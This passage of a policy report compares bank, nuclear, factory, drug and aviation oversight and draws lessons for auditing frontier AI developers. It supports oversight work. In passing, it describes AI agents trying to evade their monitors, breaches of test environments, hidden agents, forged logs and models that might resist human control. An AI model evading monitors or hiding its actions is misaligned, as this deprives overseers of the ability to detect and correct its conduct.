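The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did identify. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021, 16 months before the collapse, supervisors criticised its management of liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who want their money back,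 but they continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory.

When the bank failed, supervisors were still preparing a formal agreement that would commit it to fixing its problems. They were not waiting for permission to act. According to the review, a policy change had put pressure on staff to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The bank's rapid growth also moved it to a supervisory group with stricter standards, and the new team took time to form its own view.

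Giving evaluators at AI companies legal powers may not be enough to stop managers from ignoring their warnings. Silicon Valley Bank's overseer had such powers but used them too slowly. Automatic deadlines might have helped. For example, a finding still open after six months could go to a more senior official, who would have to enforce it or explain in writing why not. Supervisors would then be unable to leave it open simply by continuing to collect evidence.

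### How daily contact can lead to capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees, which can happen without bribes or the promise of a job. A resident inspector depends on the company's staff for explanations, soon gets to know them, and comes to trust those who explain things patiently, often rightly. Challenging them takes effort and may make them less forthcoming next time, so accepting a plausible answer is easier. After some years, the resident may see a strange condition the way the staff do, as a familiar nuisance.

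Some of this happened at Davis-Besse, where cleaning the coolers became routine maintenance and an inspection report described the clogged filters as a "distraction to plant personnel". But in its inquiry the NRC mainly blamed poor integration of information, and an inspector with no sympathy for the company could also have failed to recognise the rust. The senior resident's trust in a programme he had approved himself is a slightly different problem, since overseers can become attached to their own past judgements as well as to the people they oversee.

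There is similar evidence from banking. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. He found that staff were too deferential to banks and reluctant to speak up within their own organisation. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. They attributed the leniency to the greater weight state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their having fewer resources. A ban on taking jobs in the industry would have done little about either.

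Rotation is the most common remedy. The NRC long limited a resident to seven years at one plant. It also discourages residents from socializing with plant employees and requires them to disclose earlier relationships. But a shorter limit means more posts to fill. With 150 residents, the agency has to fill at least 21 posts a year under a seven-year limit and 15 under a ten-year limit. Hanson (2025, *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*) supported the longer limit because compulsory moves made posts hard to fill, and the Commission approved it in September 2025 (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Seven resident offices fell below 90% of their staffing that year, an improvement on previous years (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*).

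Rotation can also hide slow problems, because each newcomer takes the present state of the plant as normal. For example, three different FirstEnergy engineers were responsible for the reactor's cooling system between 1995 and 2002, and 11 of the plant's 21 system engineers had less than three years' experience in the role. The NRC task force blamed this turnover for a lack of continuity between lid inspections. With a written list of everything still unexplained, a new inspector could follow up on the previous inspector's doubts.

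A second remedy is to bring in people from elsewhere. At fuel factories, NRC rules require each resident to inspect another site for at least a week a year, to keep a sense of what is normal. Banking supervisors go further by asking many large banks the same questions at once, as in the annual stress tests, which estimate how each bank would cope with the same hypothetical recession. A bank whose answers differ from the others' then stands out, even if its own examiners no longer notice anything unusual. Visitors still depend on being briefed well, though, as the team that came to Davis-Besse in 2001 found.

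Regulators have also separated the people who gather evidence from those who decide what to do about it. NRC residents report to a regional office. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve moved the final say over major decisions about the largest banks from the local Reserve Bank to a committee drawn from Washington and several regional Reserve Banks. This protects decisions from friendships formed at the site, but it adds a stage at which information can get lost, and a committee can't correct a resident's judgement about a problem it never hears of.

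### Fewer visitors from outside

In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its inspections. Together with other recent and proposed changes, this will cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant will keep two resident inspectors, but visits by regional teams will be smaller and less frequent. Inspectors will do some of the work remotely. The agency says that plants have performed much better since 2000 and that some inspections took many hours and found very little.

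That is a reasonable argument for dropping an inspection that never finds anything. But the plan also reduces the burden on companies with a record of high performance, and Davis-Besse had such a record while its lid was corroding. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance, and the signs at Davis-Besse looked minor until somebody put them together. The NRC staff paper behind the changes mentions an unpublished formal dissent within the agency about the new method of screening findings. With fewer visits from outside colleagues, resident inspectors will also have fewer people to point out strange conditions they have got used to.

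### How far the comparison carries

| | US nuclear plants | Large US banks | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry for people on site | Federal rule | Federal law | Contract with each company |
| Power to force a repair | Can order a shutdown | Can issue binding orders | None for embedded evaluators |
| Settled standards | Detailed technical limits | Capital and liquidity rules | Few |
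| Pace of change | One reactor for decades | Months, or days in a crisis | New models within weeks |
| Similar sites to compare | Dozens | Dozens | A handful |

The legal differences are the easiest to put right. A legislature could copy the NRC's access rule almost word for word.

An NRC inspector can compare a leak with a limit in gallons per minute, but there is no accepted limit on how often an AI agent may try to evade its monitor. Without one, a company can call almost any rate normal. The experience at Davis-Besse suggests that evaluators don't have to wait for a perfect limit, since the change in the plant's leak rate over time was more informative than how far it was from the official limit. If agents tried to evade their monitor in 2 of 10,000 runs last month and 8 of 10,000 this month, an evaluator can demand an explanation without knowing what rate would be safe.

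The speed of AI development weakens the case for resident evaluators in some ways. A nuclear inspector can spend years learning one reactor, and NRC handovers between residents at fuel factories typically last about three months. In that time, an AI company may have replaced the model that the departing evaluator understood. A seven- or ten-year limit on postings would mean little in such a young industry, and evaluators may need to rotate much sooner. But rapid change also makes it more useful to have someone on site. A yearly visitor to a bank that triples in size in two years would find a very different bank each time, and AI developers change even faster.

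Most of what an AI agent does leaves a digital record, which evaluators can search at any time if the company keeps it and the agent cannot alter it. This gives them an advantage over the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who needed the reactor shut down before anyone could look closely at its lid. Software can also search thousands of reports for combinations of minor signs, which nobody did for the 2001 inspection.

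The shortage of experts is more serious, because it weakens every remedy for capture. The NRC can send a resident to another plant for a week and replace them with someone who has passed the same examination. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have few possible replacements and no equivalent team at another developer to visit. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it could leave related evidence of a problem split between evaluators who cannot share it.

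A few outsiders with the necessary clearance could partly solve this by reading the embedded team's list of unexplained events every month. They would not need desks at the company or access to its models. If several developers agreed to use the same readers, the readers could also notice when two companies had the same unexplained problem, as the NRC did when it learned of the cracks at Oconee.

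## What do periodic audits catch, and when do they fail?

An auditor has a narrower job than a resident inspector, but audits cost less and let readers compare companies. Experiments in other industries have found that audits and inspections can change how companies behave, but also that an auditor with the wrong incentives will certify a dirty factory as clean.

### From criteria to an opinion

An audit needs criteria specific enough that two competent auditors would reach the same answer, such as "nobody can copy the model's weights without a second person's approval" rather than "the company takes security seriously". The auditor decides how large an error must be to matter to readers and where errors are most likely, then gathers evidence from records, interviews and tests. A test the auditor repeats is better evidence than a manager's word.

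Auditors can rarely check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company changed its staff's access permissions thousands of times in a year, and a manager should have approved each change. An auditor checks 59 randomly chosen changes and finds an approval for every one. If 5% of all changes lacked approval, a sample of this size would include no unapproved changes only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all changes lacked approval.

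Sampling works much less well for rare events, such as the six runs behind Anthropic's three breaches. An auditor would have had to read about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

An audit ends with the auditor's opinion. Financial auditors offer two main levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", they do enough work to state that the accounts are fair in all important respects. For "limited assurance", they mostly ask questions and compare figures, and state only that they noticed nothing wrong. They can also decline to give an opinion if evidence is missing. Readers need to know the level of assurance to judge how far to rely on a clean report.

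### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid its auditor, but the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. A team could also audit no more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

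In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator, covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the factories, chosen at random, moved to a new system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random |
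| Source of the fee | The factory | A central pool |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees (about $480) | 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
| Rechecks known to auditors | None | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Engineering colleges did the rechecks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the second year, they also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system, which the auditors of those factories did not expect.

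Those rechecks showed that the old audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of factories, while the colleges found such readings at only 19%. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than factories typically paid.

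Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. If auditors' errors always favoured the factory, the published figures imply that about a third of the "compliant" readings under the old system were false, compared with about 8% under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't simply be due to better auditors. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories in the new system, and the dirtiest factories had cut theirs the most. Factories had good reason to cut pollution because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories.

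The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody rechecked them, and rechecks would be less effective if factories could keep choosing lenient auditors. The new system also did nothing about factories that avoided audits. Each year, around 30% of the factories in the study submitted no report.

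Rechecks could work in both frontier AI and Gujarat's textile industry, despite their many differences. If an auditor falsified five results and each had a 20% chance of a recheck, there would be a 67% chance that someone rechecked at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 27.5 person-weeks, so repeating a fifth of it might take five or six person-weeks. The developer would have to keep the relevant checkpoints and data so that evaluators could repeat the tests.

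Regulators can also check whether results cluster just below a limit, as they did in Gujarat. This is harder with only a handful of AI developers. Anthropic privately estimated its research speed-up at just below the factor of two in its early-warning threshold, but one company's figure isn't enough to show a pattern. A regulator could still ask for the calculation whenever a result falls just within a limit.

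### Inspections at random in California

An accurate audit is useful only if it leads to safer conduct, and a natural experiment in California gives some evidence that inspections can make workplaces safer. The state's workplace safety regulator chose some sites for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these sites with 409 similar ones that were eligible but that the regulator had not picked.

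In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. This implies that the average cost per injury fell by about 19% (0.74 / 0.91 = 0.81), whereas it should have risen if firms had merely stopped reporting minor injuries. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

The study measures the effect of an inspection but not the effect of knowing that one might come, since every eligible firm faced the same chance of inspection. The programme may therefore have prevented more injuries than the comparison shows. The inspections also covered hazards that inspectors knew how to recognise and firms knew how to fix, such as a missing machine guard. They would probably help less with a risk that nobody yet understands.

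There are too few frontier developers to repeat this study with them, but an auditor could randomise within a company. For example, the auditor could pick 20 of 40 research teams at random, check how well they follow the rules for running AI agents, and then compare how often agents bypass their monitors in the audited and unaudited teams over the next three months. Teams talk to each other, so the unaudited teams might also improve, which would make the audit look less effective than it was.

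### Weeks of warning

Companies can also prepare for an audit if they know it is coming. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always inspects drug factories in the United States unannounced. But the US Government Accountability Office found that the FDA gave foreign factories that make medicines for American patients up to 12 weeks' notice, which may have let them fix problems before inspectors arrived.

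In January 2014 the FDA began a pilot program in India of inspections with little or no warning. The journalist Katherine Eban (2019) describes the first visit, to a factory owned by the drug company Ranbaxy. Officials feared that the planned Monday inspection had leaked, so the investigators came on Sunday. They found dozens of workers completing and backdating records, along with a notebook listing the documents still to forge. At another factory, the paperwork for sterility tests was in perfect order but the samples did not exist, so an auditor who relied on the records could have checked every page without finding an error.

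The pilot's statistics are weaker evidence than these scenes. According to Eban, the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. She writes that the pilot covered all inspections in India, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing* says the agency picked sites it believed had significant problems. If the committee is right, part of the increase came from inspecting worse factories. The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 without explaining why.

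The FDA has been running a better test in India and China since March 2022. This second pilot, described in GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), compares inspections announced at least eight weeks ahead with those announced 72 hours ahead or less. The agency plans about 250 of each. In October 2025 the pilot was about 61% complete and the evaluation was still in progress, according to Sweeney's *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (2025).

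Even the full pilot may not show whether advance notice affects what inspectors find. In 2019, 13% of all FDA drug inspections led to the most serious finding. If that is the rate with notice and the true rate without it is 60% higher, at about 21%, then 250 inspections of each kind have only about a two-in-three chance of showing a statistically clear difference. The FDA announced in May 2025, without waiting for the answer, that it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

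Unannounced visits are expensive for drug inspectors. In the FDA's pilot, two people go on each visit for their safety, and on one early visit they found that the factory had gone out of business. Surprise should cost much less at an AI company, because an auditor can announce the visit but keep secret which records it will cover, then ask on arrival for all the logs from a randomly chosen week in the past. Staff would have little time to forge the logs, especially if the company had already copied them to a system that staff couldn't edit. But language models make it easy to forge convincing text, so the auditor should compare the logs with records that are harder to invent consistently, such as network traffic and computing bills.

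### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that lacks inspectors can delegate the work to the company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let Boeing employees check much of the company's compliance with safety rules on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these delegates, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The arrangement is practical because the people who best understand a new aircraft usually work for its manufacturer.

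Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a single faulty sensor led flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, one of the delegates accepted a plan in 2013 to present MCAS outside the company as part of an older system, because calling it new could bring closer scrutiny and more pilot training. Several delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, with a result he considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

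Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the change.

The FAA had detailed criteria, and the delegates had the skill and access to apply them. The arrangement failed because what the delegates knew did not reach the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who could serve as a delegate and banning companies from interfering with delegates' work.

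Several AI arrangements also rely on a company's own checkers. California's SB 53 has developers summarise the risks of their internal use of models, and the White House Accord has a company team test the company's controls. Such teams can be useful to managers, but a regulator who relies on them needs to be able to talk to them without their managers present. The regulator also needs a list of everything that has changed since the last review. Approval of an AI agent that can only read files should not carry over when the company lets it run code, just as approval of the early MCAS should not have covered the stronger version.

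### Assurance levels for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose adapting the idea of assurance levels to AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that let readers tell a brief check from a deep one. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust and how much of the company the audit covers. The third column of the table illustrates how an auditor might handle one claim, that a company monitors all its internal agents.

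| Level | What the auditor relies on | Checking the claim about monitoring | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company supplies, mostly about a particular system | Test the monitor on agents the company lists | Yes, the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements, a wider view of its risks | Use logs and interviews to see whether the list is complete | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
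| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, across systems and procedures | Compare the list with independent records of computing use | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Show that the company is not hiding agents or forging records | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers, including companies whose models are up to a year behind the best. Auditors would have access to model internals, training processes, records of governance, information on how computing power is allocated, and interviews with staff, with more access at higher levels. By that standard, METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was near the bottom of the scale, since METR itself warned that a developer could game it.

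Higher levels also take more time, because the auditor has to verify more of the company's claims independently. At AAL-1, an auditor could test one monitor in a week or two. At AAL-2, confirming that a list of agents is complete could take longer than that in a company with thousands of staff. AAL-4 would probably require someone to watch continuously, since a company could start hiding agents the day after the auditor left.

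Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For instance, an opinion on a monitor would lapse when the company replaced the model that does the monitoring. This is a better rule than a fixed expiry date, although readers would have to find out that the opinion had lapsed. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of doing audits but also an interest in a larger market for them.

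### What will the state audits be worth?

The assurance level of Illinois's yearly audits will depend heavily on how the auditor works. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it widely. An auditor could read the company's test reports and confirm that each model on its list has one, which would provide AAL-1 assurance at best. To get closer to AAL-2, the auditor would search the company's computing records for models missing from the list and rerun a few of the tests.

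In the Gujarat experiment, the auditors who invented readings held certificates from the regulator, which is a reason to be wary of relying on an auditor's credentials. California's new validation process and registry for AI auditors, and the licensing of verifiers in the federal FRONTIER Act, may keep out incompetent firms, but they will not by themselves stop a competent firm from slanting its reports to please its client. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off bad auditors, but that power is of little use without an independent way to discover false reports.

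A public body could provide that check. Congress created one for the auditors of listed companies through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This independent board decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Listed companies still pay their auditors, and Congress did not make them change audit firms regularly, though three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued for it. A state could go further by assigning auditors to developers and collecting the fees itself, as in the Gujarat experiment. It would have few assignments to make, because only a few developers are large enough to need an audit.

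### Is there anything to audit against?

In September 2026 Cotra objected that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" when the danger is that people lose control of AI. Auditors compare conduct with criteria, and she thinks hardly any criteria exist for this danger. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies' safety claims are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Even a sound judgement might soon be out of date, because AI could suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

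Cotra wants outsiders to prioritize producing new evidence. They would form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can, rather than check a company's argument line by line. Other companies could then copy what works, since competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one unnoticed. Cotra works for METR, which carries out investigations of this kind, but she wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She also thinks it is valuable to audit whether companies comply with safety policies.

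The main reply is that developers already do many things an auditor can check. Brundage and colleagues say that audits should cover information security, among other risks, and that the criteria should include companies' own safety policies. Whether an auditor has a criterion to apply depends a good deal on the question.

| Question | Can an auditor answer it now? |
|---|---|
| Can one employee copy the model's weights without approval? | Yes, against the security policy |
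| Did the company run the tests its framework promises? | Yes, against the framework |
| Is a test environment really cut off from the internet? | Yes, by trying to connect |
| Does the monitor catch enough misbehaviour? | Partly; an auditor can measure its catch rate, but nobody has agreed what is enough |
| Would the model resist human control if it had the chance? | No |

The incidents of 2026 support this reply. An auditor could have found the internet connection behind Anthropic's three breaches in minutes by trying to open a website from the test environment, without measuring the models' intentions. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked in June whether staff had written rules for stopping an evaluation after a security alert.

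But a company can follow its own policy perfectly and still be dangerous if the policy is weak. Audits could also weaken policies. A company that promises to test every model before any internal use might fail its audit because of one forgotten prototype, while a company that promises to test models "where appropriate" can hardly fail. Auditors can counter this by listing promises too vague to check and by reporting when a company replaces a precise promise with a vague one. Regulators can also set a minimum that every policy must contain.

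Cotra and the supporters of auditing disagree mostly about where scarce specialists should spend their time. Checking access controls and test environments takes security engineers more than it takes the few people who can study whether a model is scheming, so a developer can have both kinds of work done at once. Those few people would do better to develop measurements that ordinary auditors could use later than to certify a company's claim that its models are "aligned" when nobody can say what evidence would refute it. For example, METR could plant known misbehaviour in a developer's logs, publish how much of it the monitor caught, and repeat the test at other companies. With results from several companies, a regulator could set a minimum catch rate, and an auditor could check it every year.
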